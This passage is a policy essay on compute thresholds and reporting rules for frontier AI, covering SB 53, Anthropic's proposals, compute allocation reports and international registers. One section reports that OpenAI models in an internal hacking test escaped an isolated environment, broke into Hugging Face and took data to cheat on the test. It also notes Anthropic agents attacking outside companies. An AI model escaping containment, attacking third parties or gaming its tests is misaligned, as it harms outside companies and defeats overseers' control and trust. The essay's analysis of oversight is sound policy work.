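The table applies four versions of these tests to five invented companies. The third version requires a training run above 10^25 FLOP and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

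| Company | Run above 10^26 | Run above 10^25 | Run above 10^25, and size | Capacity above 10^26 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with efficient models; biggest run 6×10^25, AI revenue $20 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory with no product; biggest run 2×10^26, spends $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up; biggest run 1.5×10^25, revenue $30 million, spends $60 million | No | Yes | No | No |
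| Developer with many small runs; biggest 8×10^24, spends $1.5 billion | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bank that uses 15,000 chips to detect fraud | No | No | No | Yes |

The capacity test is the only one that covers a developer with many small training runs, but unlike the other tests, it also covers a bank that trains no general-purpose models. This is tolerable if the bank just has to file a one-page return stating this. Meeting the capacity test would be a poor reason to make the bank write a safety plan.

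### What a threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves out

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is the main evidence against relying on that threshold alone. IT之家 reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He also expected progress to speed up as AI systems take over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

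The disclosure is weaker than it first appears because McCandlish gave no totals and did not say which stages of training he had counted. In the earlier example of a model with a private teacher, the wider of two defensible counting rules gave more than three times the compute of the narrower one. A Claude model at 5×10^25 under a narrow rule could therefore be well above 10^26 under a wide one. Anthropic also had a motive for making the disclosure, because a federal bill it had drafted was being criticized for using the lower threshold. However, McCandlish said 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

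Jared Kaplan gave the same upper bound on the same day and published figures that help explain it. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capabilities index that Anthropic uses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and scored 127 and 142.5. Kaplan attributes the differences to large-scale reinforcement learning, which he says can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a compute threshold would reflect part of the improvement only if it included reinforcement learning, as SB 53's does.

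A legislature can fix much of this without changing which companies it covers. The law could require any developer with a run above 10^26 FLOP to list all its runs above, say, 10^24. Anthropic's smaller Claude models would then appear in the register as long as one of its models passed the higher threshold. But a very efficient developer might have a leading model and no run above 10^26, so the law also needs a lower threshold or a size test.

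### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test of hacking skills found a previously unknown flaw in a server that handled software packages. They used it to reach the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took information that would help them cheat on the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

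SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents had been in force for six months, but California said that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish later blamed the law's reliance on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for leaving the incident outside the rules.

The state seems to have intended a different threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says reportable incidents must involve death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths, a chemical or biological weapon, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. The break-in apparently injured nobody, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories had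 recently disclosed caused damage on that scale.

On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered two state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. The resulting recommendations would remove the requirement of harm, so developers would have to report any loss of control. Published accounts of the order and the recommendations do not mention the models' training compute as the reason for the gap in reporting.

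McCandlish could still be partly right, because the law has a compute test as well as a harm test. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most kinds of reportable incident must involve a frontier model. If the OpenAI models were trained with less compute than that, they would have met neither test. But OpenAI keeps such figures secret, and McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. He was in a position to know about Anthropic's own agents, which also attacked outside companies, but his remark was about Hugging Face.

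So a threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone would not have made the attack reportable. Dropping the harm requirement alone would have done so only if the models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A compute register would have helped a little, because the state could have looked up GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype, and everyone would now know whether the compute threshold was part of the problem. The register would need to include unreleased models, since one of the two was never meant for the public.

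In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation. The request makes sense even if the compute threshold stays the same.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June 2026. According to Baker Botts, the rules would cover a company only if it trains very large models and either has AI revenue above $500 million a year or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic then drafted a federal bill based on the framework and shared it with members of Congress. Covered developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular review by outside evaluators.

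The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the bill in October. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

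Sacks would have a good argument if compute alone determined who must report. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, which a start-up with ordinary venture funding can afford. Chips have improved since then, so the cost has probably fallen.

Forecasts suggest a slower spread than he implied. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, roughly twice as many as would exceed 10^26 (45 to 148). One developer may release several models a year, so even 306 models might come from only a few dozen companies. Kumar and Manning also expected each year to add more models than the last, which supports the word "eventually". Their forecast depends on outside estimates of training compute. If outsiders overestimated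 Anthropic's compute, as McCandlish says, they may have overestimated other developers' too, and both ranges could be too high.

Most of Sacks's objection fails because of the financial tests. Under the June framework, a start-up with $30 million in revenue and $60 million in research spending stays exempt however many models it trains above 10^25. A start-up that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research is not small. But the bill is an early draft, and Sacks's objection would be much stronger if the final version left out these tests.

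He could be right in the longer run for two other reasons. With inflation at 3 per cent, a fixed threshold of $500 million would be worth about a quarter less after ten years. Software companies also keep adding AI features, so more of their revenue will count as AI revenue. The compute test would then have to keep ordinary software companies out, and whether it does depends on the counting rules. A company that adapts an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B would pass 10^25 on its first day if it must count the original training, but might never get there if it counts only the compute it added.

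The two sides were also arguing about heavier duties than reporting. Outside evaluators and safety plans are expensive, and there is a fair case for requiring them only of large companies. A form listing a few training runs costs so little to complete that exempting smaller companies from it is hard to justify. A sensible law could therefore require a compute report from anyone who trains a model above 10^25 FLOP, and use the financial tests only for the duties that cost more. It could require the short return from large developers with no run above 10^25 FLOP, and from anyone with capacity above 10^26 FLOP a year.

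### How a fixed line ages

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer needs 10^26 FLOP to train a model with some dangerous capability, and that better algorithms divide that amount by three each year. This is slightly faster than the nine-month doubling mentioned earlier, which is about 2.5 times a year.

Suppose also that the world's largest training run in January 2027 uses 5×10^26 FLOP, and that the largest run grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported in 2024. The last column shows a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run.

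| January | Compute for the same capability | Largest run | One-tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0×10^26 | 5.0×10^26 | 5.0×10^25 |
| 2028 | 3.3×10^25 | 2.0×10^27 | 2.0×10^26 |
| 2029 | 1.1×10^25 | 8.0×10^27 | 8.0×10^26 |
| 2030 | 3.7×10^24 | 3.2×10^28 | 3.2×10^27 |

A threshold of 10^26 stops covering new models with this capability almost at once. Lowering it to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would extend coverage to about 25 months, and a further tenfold cut would add roughly two more years.

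Over the same period, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far below the frontier. By 2030 the largest run in the example would be 3,200 times the EU's threshold. A government that wants to follow a particular capability has to divide its threshold by three every year, while one that wants to cover only the leading developers has to multiply it by four. In the example, the two ideal thresholds differ by a factor of two in 2027 and almost 900 in 2030.

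Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold would add a fairly stable number of models each year. They expected a rule covering all models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date to add a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. To apply such a rule, a regulator needs reliable figures on the largest runs, which compute reports would supply. But a relative threshold would miss any developer that matched the leaders with much less compute, as Anthropic says it has been doing.

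The assumed rates could easily be wrong. If most new Claude models are still below 10^26 FLOP, the largest runs of at least one leading developer may be growing more slowly than fourfold a year. Algorithmic progress might also be faster than threefold a year. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, published a study based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study measured overall development, not just algorithms, but if algorithmic progress also doubled in speed, the compute requirement would fall ninefold a year, and lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would gain about a year.

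Lowering the threshold to follow one capability would also burden small developers. At the 2024 price, the 3.7×10^24 FLOP in the last row would cost about $2.6 million, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. If the threshold fell automatically, Sacks would eventually be right. At that level it would be better to exempt small organisations from everything except the short return.

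### Compute allocation reports

A compute allocation report covers everything a company does with its chips, most of which a list of training runs leaves out. Governments have become particularly interested in the use of chips to run AI systems that do AI research. Many people fear this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human input and progress becomes much faster.

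On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations on compute reporting that its Government Operations Agency had drawn up with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AIs doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. This account comes from Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who strongly supports the plan. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the disclosure slightly differently, as the amount of computing power developers use to automate AI development. Random Length News confirms that the state could impose a cap.

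The rest of the plan would have the state set minimum safety standards, license outside evaluators and order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Developers would have 48 hours to report most serious incidents instead of 15 days.

All of this needs legislation. Wiblin points out that when the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the plan, he mentioned standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown powers but not the cap. Wiblin adds that a law California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The first quarterly report would then arrive around April 2028. An urgency measure takes effect on signature but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

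The legislature might do well to put the reporting requirement and the cap in separate bills. More members may accept the reporting requirement, and it would stay in force if a court struck down the cap. The EU combined reporting and charging in its aviation law, and later suspended both for long-haul flights.

At the federal level, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposed in August that covered developers file confidential disclosures about the automation of their research, both quarterly and whenever there is a material change. The advocacy group wants the disclosures to keep government standards from falling behind developments at the frontier. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on a framework from the same group in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton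 was working out the government's relationship with developers.

The extra filing after a material change is a useful addition to California's plan. Without it, a company could automate much of its research in January and not have to tell the state until April. But someone has to define "material". One simple rule would require a new report within two weeks if the number of chip-hours that AI systems use for research has grown by half since the last report.

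Confidentiality makes sense here because allocation figures are probably more sensitive than training totals. Anthropic redacted a good deal of METR's study. McCandlish explained that details about the causes of the speed-up were commercially valuable and could show others how to go faster.

The hardest part is defining what counts as AI research by AI systems. For a hypothetical company with about 91,000 chips, which provide 200 million chip-hours in a quarter, a narrow definition would count only the AI agents' own computation. A middle definition would add the experiments that agents start on their own, and a wide one would also add any development work that relies heavily on AI.

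| Use of chips | Million chip-hours | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 90 | No | No | No |
| Training models for release | 40 | No | No | No |
| AI agents that plan experiments and write code | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments that the agents start | 24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments that staff start with AI-written code | 16 | No | No | Yes |
| Generating training data with models | 14 | No | No | Yes |
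| AI agents that test models for safety | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| **Share of AI research by AI systems** | **200 in total** | **5 per cent** | **17 per cent** | **35 per cent** |

With a cap of 20 per cent, the company complies under the first two definitions but has to cut this work by more than two-fifths under the third.

The middle definition is closest to what people worry about, but companies could easily get around it. If an engineer had to click "approve" before each experiment, the 24 million chip-hours would move to the row for experiments that staff start, and the share would fall from 17 to 5 per cent. Wiblin argues more generally that the law has to define AI research so that companies cannot avoid the definition by relabelling their work. One defence is to ask who designed the experiment rather than who started it. Auditors could then pick jobs at random from the company's scheduling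 records and ask the engineers what they had contributed.

A company can also easily lower its share without doing any less automated research. If it rents another 200 million chip-hours and uses them all to serve customers, the middle definition gives 34 out of 400, or 8.5 per cent, instead of 17. Leaving customers out of the total would avoid this, but it would also raise the share under the original figures from 17 to 31 per cent, so a cap would need a different number. On this point an amount, the wording in Jefferson Public Radio's account, is better than a share. The report should therefore give chip-hours for each row and let the regulator work out any percentages.

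Separate rows would also help a government that does not want a cap. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift resources to serving users, building new applications or making further automation safer. The regulator could not tell whether the company had done so if the form combined all research in one figure. Under this proposal, the regulator would also have to treat the last row of the table as a welcome use of AI agents, whereas the wide definition counts it against the company.

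Allocation reports cover a whole company rather than a single training run, so it makes sense to base the requirement on company size or total computing power. A per-run threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss a developer that never exceeds it but has thousands of AI agents working on its next model.

### Revising the trigger

No threshold in this area is likely to last, so a law should specify in advance how its threshold will change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as update its value, and that a clear statement of the desired outcome guide the design. The ageing example shows why that statement is needed. A regulator told only to keep the threshold "up to date" would not know whether to raise or lower it.

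SB 53 leaves the decision with the legislature. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the state's Department of Technology recommends updates every year, taking account of technical developments, international standards and the views of interested groups. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If lawmakers act on them on the usual timetable, the new threshold will take effect in January 2028 and will rest on evidence from 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would by then be a third of what it was when the department made its recommendations.

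According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, without waiting for a vote. But this would have given a single elected official wide discretion over which companies the law covered. The European Commission already has a comparable power over the compute threshold in the AI Act.

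A compromise is to let the statute set a range and the regulator choose a threshold within it. The legislature might allow a reporting threshold anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Only the legislature could move the threshold outside that range or set the thresholds for heavier duties. The regulator could add a new measure to the reporting form, such as chip-hours used by AI agents, but could not attach a penalty or a cap to it. Newly covered companies would have perhaps six months to prepare.

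Casper and colleagues suggested a review every three to six months. Progress of threefold a year amounts to a factor of only 1.7 in six months, which hardly justifies a new rule, so an annual review seems enough for now. If progress doubles in speed, a review every six months would cover the same amount of change. The regulator should also hold a special review when a model below the threshold causes a serious incident or performs as well in independent tests as models above it.

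A review needs evidence about the companies that the law leaves out. According to SB 53's findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation (California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025)). Those companies don't file reports, so the regulator can't use reports to tell when that has happened. Each year it could send a short questionnaire to a sample of developers below the threshold and compare the answers with test results and incident records. When the threshold rises, it should ask the developers that drop out for the same information for at least two years, so that its figures from before and after the change remain comparable.

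Whoever sets a new threshold should publish the reasons for it and an estimate of how many companies it will cover. A year later, the reports will show whether the estimate was right. If a regulator expected 12 companies and received filings from 60, it would have good grounds to raise the threshold, and Sacks would have evidence that his critics could check.

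## Joining national reports into an international system

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model in country A, using 6×10^25 FLOP, and then moves it to a data centre in country B for reinforcement learning, which takes another 5×10^25 FLOP. Each country requires reports of training runs above 10^26 FLOP but counts only the computation on its own territory. Neither receives a report, although the run took 1.1×10^26 FLOP in total.

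If a developer splits a training run between two countries, both could require it to report the run's worldwide compute instead of only the domestic share. The developer would then report 1.1×10^26 operations to each country, and an international body that added up the national figures would count the run twice. To avoid double counting, both reports need the same run identifier.

| Counting rule | Reported to A | Reported to B | International sum |
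|---|---|---|---|
| Only work on national territory | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Whole run, no shared identifier | 1.1×10^26 | 1.1×10^26 | 2.2×10^26 |
| Whole run, shared identifier | 1.1×10^26 | 1.1×10^26 | 1.1×10^26 |

A law should define a training run by the parameters it changes. All computation that contributes to one set of parameters would count towards the same total, whichever country the chips are in and whoever owns them. The reporting threshold should apply to that total. Otherwise a developer could do 9×10^24 FLOP of the work in each of twelve countries and never reach a local threshold of 10^25.

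Errors matter more near a threshold. If the figure for each part of the example run could be wrong by 10 per cent, the run took between 9.9×10^25 and 1.21×10^26 FLOP, and the two governments could disagree in good faith about whether it passed 10^26. A reporting threshold of 10^25 would at least ensure that both had the figures.

When a training run is split between countries, it is unclear which country's total it belongs to. If a developer headquartered in country C uses 6×10^25 operations in country A and 5×10^25 in country B, a count by location assigns those amounts to A and B, while a count by headquarters assigns everything to C. The choice would matter under national limits, because Chinese developers have rented chips in other countries' data centres. The reporting form should ask for both the location of the work and the developer's home country, so that negotiators can choose a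 method later.

### From a pilot to international limits

The first jurisdiction to introduce compute reporting could work towards an international system in six stages: a confidential pilot, mandatory reports, checked reports, mutual recognition with a second jurisdiction, pooled international totals and, if states agree, limits. Each stage should produce something that the next one needs.

In the pilot, the regulator asks the largest developers to fill in the form for one finished run each, with no penalties. This needn't involve many companies, since Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest. The form is ready for general use when two officials working separately from the same answers reach the same total. The pilot fails if companies send totals without showing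 their method, or if several large developers refuse to take part. A refusal would still not be a reason to stop, because it would show that companies need to be legally required to report the figures.

Mandatory reports should run for at least four quarters before anyone relies on them, because a regulator can't tell a trend from a mistake in a single return. Two signs of failure would be well-known models missing from the register and companies reorganising to fall below the threshold. A government may also end the reporting duty. Belfield planned his international agency on top of domestic rules that included President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked four months after Belfield's paper appeared.

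In the third stage, auditors compare a random sample of reports with invoices and job records. The regulator could move to the next stage once most of the sampled totals are right to within 10 per cent and it knows why the others are wrong. The regulator should be suspicious if auditors approve every report, since verifiers approved ship reports that contained obvious errors. It should also be concerned if auditors can check domestic sites but can't get records from abroad.

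Mutual recognition means that two jurisdictions accept each other's checked reports, so a developer files only once. Before agreeing to this, both regulators should process the same few training runs and compare their results. These may well differ, as in the earlier example of a model whose training compute came to 8.8×10^24 FLOP under one counting rule and 2.8×10^25 under another. The regulators can still cooperate, but only if they exchange the items that make up each total and not just the totals. Mutual recognition fails if developers all file with the more lenient regulator.

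The EU could probably reach an arrangement with South Korea fairly easily, since Korean law already uses a compute threshold. That arrangement would test the procedure, but it would cover far less compute than one with the United States, because most frontier development takes place there and in China. An American state could take a smaller step by accepting a copy of the European form directly from the company, which would require no exchange between governments.

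An international body could then start to pool national figures, beginning with chip capacity because it depends less on disputed counting rules. The main test is whether the national figures roughly match manufacturers' sales. Suppose manufacturers have sold chips equivalent to 10 million H100s and national registers contain 8 million. That total would be good enough for studying how fast capacity is growing, but not for setting a limit, because the missing 2 million could perform about 5.4×10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, enough for more than 50 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

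Limits would also give a company a strong reason to understate its compute use if the true figure meant cancelling a run. Governments might help their own companies to cheat. States would therefore need to detect undeclared runs while they were under way, which none of the earlier stages requires. If they cannot, they should stop at pooled totals, which would still be useful.

The sequence may be too slow. If each of the first four stages took a year, a system that began in January 2027 would start pooling totals in 2031. But some stages can overlap. The IMO was already negotiating its data system when the EU adopted its own law, and governments could discuss a common form during the first pilot.

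A serious accident might also lead governments to skip several stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would give states 120 days after it took effect to locate and register their AI clusters. A country starting from nothing would probably miss that deadline, but one whose data centres already report their chips each year would have most of the register on file.

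### Provisions for the first law

The alignment clause in the EU's shipping law required a review after an international agreement but left the outcome open, and European and global reporting still run in parallel. A compute law could be more specific. If two or more jurisdictions agreed on common reporting rules, it could require the regulator to publish a comparison with the domestic rules within six months. The regulator could then adopt the common definitions and deadlines, but the legislature would have to approve any change that removed information from the form. The domestic duty should stay in force until the international system has produced a full year of usable reports, because ending it when states sign an agreement could leave a gap of several years in the record.

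Common units are easy to write into a law, but drafters need to choose them carefully. The EU counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have developers use the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The two rules give the same total for 8-bit and 16-bit training, but the treaty would presumably count a 32-bit operation as about two operations. A form that records operations separately for each number format would work under both rules.

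The law can identify companies by the legal entity identifier that financial regulators already share. The regulator in the country where a training run starts could issue an identifier for the run, and other regulators would reuse it.

Permission to share data needs more detail, because a company that filed in confidence will want to know who else may see its figures. The law should list the items the regulator may share, require the recipient to protect them as well as the regulator does, and forbid their use for trade policy or to help a competitor. It should also allow exchanges with any "jurisdiction" rather than any "state", because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the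 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it is not a party to the main treaty.

The table shows one possible division of access.

| Item | Home regulator | Partner regulator | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute, by stage and country | Yes | Yes | Rounded total for each run |
| Chips at each site | Yes | Only for sites that took part in a shared run | National total |
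| Parameters and training tokens | Yes | No | No |
| Capacity reserved for defence | Total only | If governments agree | If governments agree |

Leaving out company names would give developers little anonymity. There are only five to ten large developers, so an expert could often guess which one had just finished the year's biggest run. The international body could wait six months before releasing figures to member governments, or combine several runs in one total, but either step would make the data less useful. Companies should be told about this risk of being identified at the start and not promised complete secrecy.

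The exemption for military models is likely to be the most controversial part. Governments will want one, and a developer could try to hide a commercial run under it. The law could require a security-cleared official to confirm each exemption and record the total chip capacity exempted. If a government later told its partners that 4 per cent of its capacity was exempt, they would know how much was missing from its reports without learning what the chips were used for.

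### Proposals for an international body

Belfield proposed an international agency that would build on domestic regulation. It would harmonise national rules and monitor compliance, somewhat as the IAEA does for nuclear energy, and would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. He expected it to grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which would start with joint model evaluations and later try audits of data centres. A separate agreement would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import advanced chips.

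Access to advanced chips would be a strong incentive for a country without a chip industry, but a weaker one for China. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get under licence. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been few orders for it because China is trying to develop its own chips. Trump has said he would accept selling China no chips at all, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A government can hardly offer access as a reward if it may withdraw it for unrelated reasons.

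In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed that an international organisation certify jurisdictions rather than companies. It would check whether a country's rules for civilian AI met common standards. Other countries could then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could withhold chips from them. The proposal adds market access to chip supply as an incentive, and resembles the pressure the EU put on ships through its ports. Certification would also be a natural extension of mutual recognition, since two regulators that have compared their methods have in effect certified each other. But it works less well if the country that fails is too important a trading partner to exclude, as the EU found with American gas.

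Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose much stricter rules. They believe that superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction, and they would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Before starting a run, developers would have to report it and show the training code, data and expected compute. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

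A domestic register with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would only help such a treaty to a limited extent. The treaty would ban every run in the register, and the smaller runs that inspectors had to approve would be missing from it. At the price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, the computation for a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000, so the inspectors would have to deal with universities and small companies as well as large developers. Chip registers would be more useful to the treaty. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and governments would update their registers every 90 days.

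The limit of 16 chips is meant to make large illegal training runs impractically slow. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but this assumes the chips run at peak speed. At 35 per cent utilisation, the chips would need about three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost six years to reach 10^24. The limit is therefore somewhat safer than the draft suggests, unless someone secretly links many small clusters.

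The draft treaty also includes a hypothetical gradual path. The United States and China would first make limited declarations about chips, then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres. They would also notify each other before major training runs. Other countries could voluntarily use the same format to disclose how many data centres and large models they had. These middle steps are much closer to compute reporting than the treaty itself, and governments could take them without accepting the case for a ban.

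The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, an initiative of the G7 group of rich democracies that produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework is not a register of training compute, and compute figures would need a confidential channel. But the OECD has staff, a common form and experience with the tax reporting standard, which spread well beyond the OECD's rich members. The OECD seems the best place to test a shared compute form soon, but it would be a poor place to negotiate limits because China is not a member.

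### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to exchange figures on training. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to The Straits Times (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

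On 10 November Bessent described plans to exchange views on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

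Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may accept an arrangement with China but reject an international agency. If so, a direct exchange of reports would have a better chance than Belfield's plan.

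The incident channel might lead to reporting rules sooner than the guardrails do. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Compute reports would follow the same order. They could also help the channel, since an official warned about a model could check the register to see who had trained it and where.

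Analysts doubt that the two governments will go much further soon. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The dispute over chips also continues. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reported that the Shenzhen meeting came only days after new American restrictions and that China had threatened countermeasures. The leaders' next opportunity to meet was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

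American companies have meanwhile made voluntary commitments under a White House accord. On 3 December, officials and six companies agreed on deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of 2026. By the end of January, each is to set minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. None of these deadlines concerns training compute, but once the auditors are in place, a law could also require them to check compute reports.

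Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants binding rules. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. On 30 November he outlined legislation. It would include risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models, independent tests, and evaluators with access similar to employees'. Common Dreams reports that he also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He still rejected a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

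His international policy is mainly to preserve the American lead. According to Infocom, he wants Congress to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad. That might give American developers time to be more careful, but it would also make it harder to ask China for an inventory of its chips. At home, he would let states adopt stricter rules than the federal minimum, which would allow a state reporting law.

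Anthropic also said it had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. If the company had been required to report planned runs, a regulator would already have had the original schedule and could have confirmed the delay. Without that requirement, outsiders have to rely on the company's statement. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, doubts that Anthropic will support a law as strong as the one in Amodei's essay. He says the only federal bill it has supported included none of the measures the essay describes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced development. Compute reports would be useful under either approach, although neither Amodei's five proposals nor the published accounts of the US–China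 talks appear to include them.

### How far the earlier cases apply to AI

Some of the conditions that helped earlier reporting rules spread also apply to compute reporting. Countries with large markets can require reports from foreign developers, and developers already have most of the figures they would need to report. Developers that face several national forms may come to prefer one international form, as shipowners did. But AI differs from shipping in ways that could outweigh these advantages.

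Shipping and AI differ in the number of companies that would report. The EU's ship register covers more than 12,000 vessels, so a few missing reports barely affect the total, whereas one missing AI developer could account for the largest training run in the world. But a regulator can know every large AI developer, ask follow-up questions and notice immediately when one fails to report. The supply chain is also concentrated. Belfield notes that only one to three companies operate at many stages of AI chip production, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Having so few companies mostly helps a reporting system, though it makes confidentiality harder to protect.

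The military value of the data is a more serious problem. A list of large AI clusters could help an enemy choose targets or estimate what a rival's armed forces can do, whereas a ship's fuel use reveals little about a navy. Still, states have exchanged militarily sensitive information before. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their capital ships and tonnage, and the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union confidentially exchanged the locations of strategic weapons.

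These treaties show that rivals can share military data when each receives the other's. But the states agreed on the declarations and the limits together, so the treaties aren't evidence that a domestic reporting law leads to such an exchange. Compute reporting may therefore spread among allies much as tax reporting did, while an exchange between the United States and China would depend on a separate political bargain.

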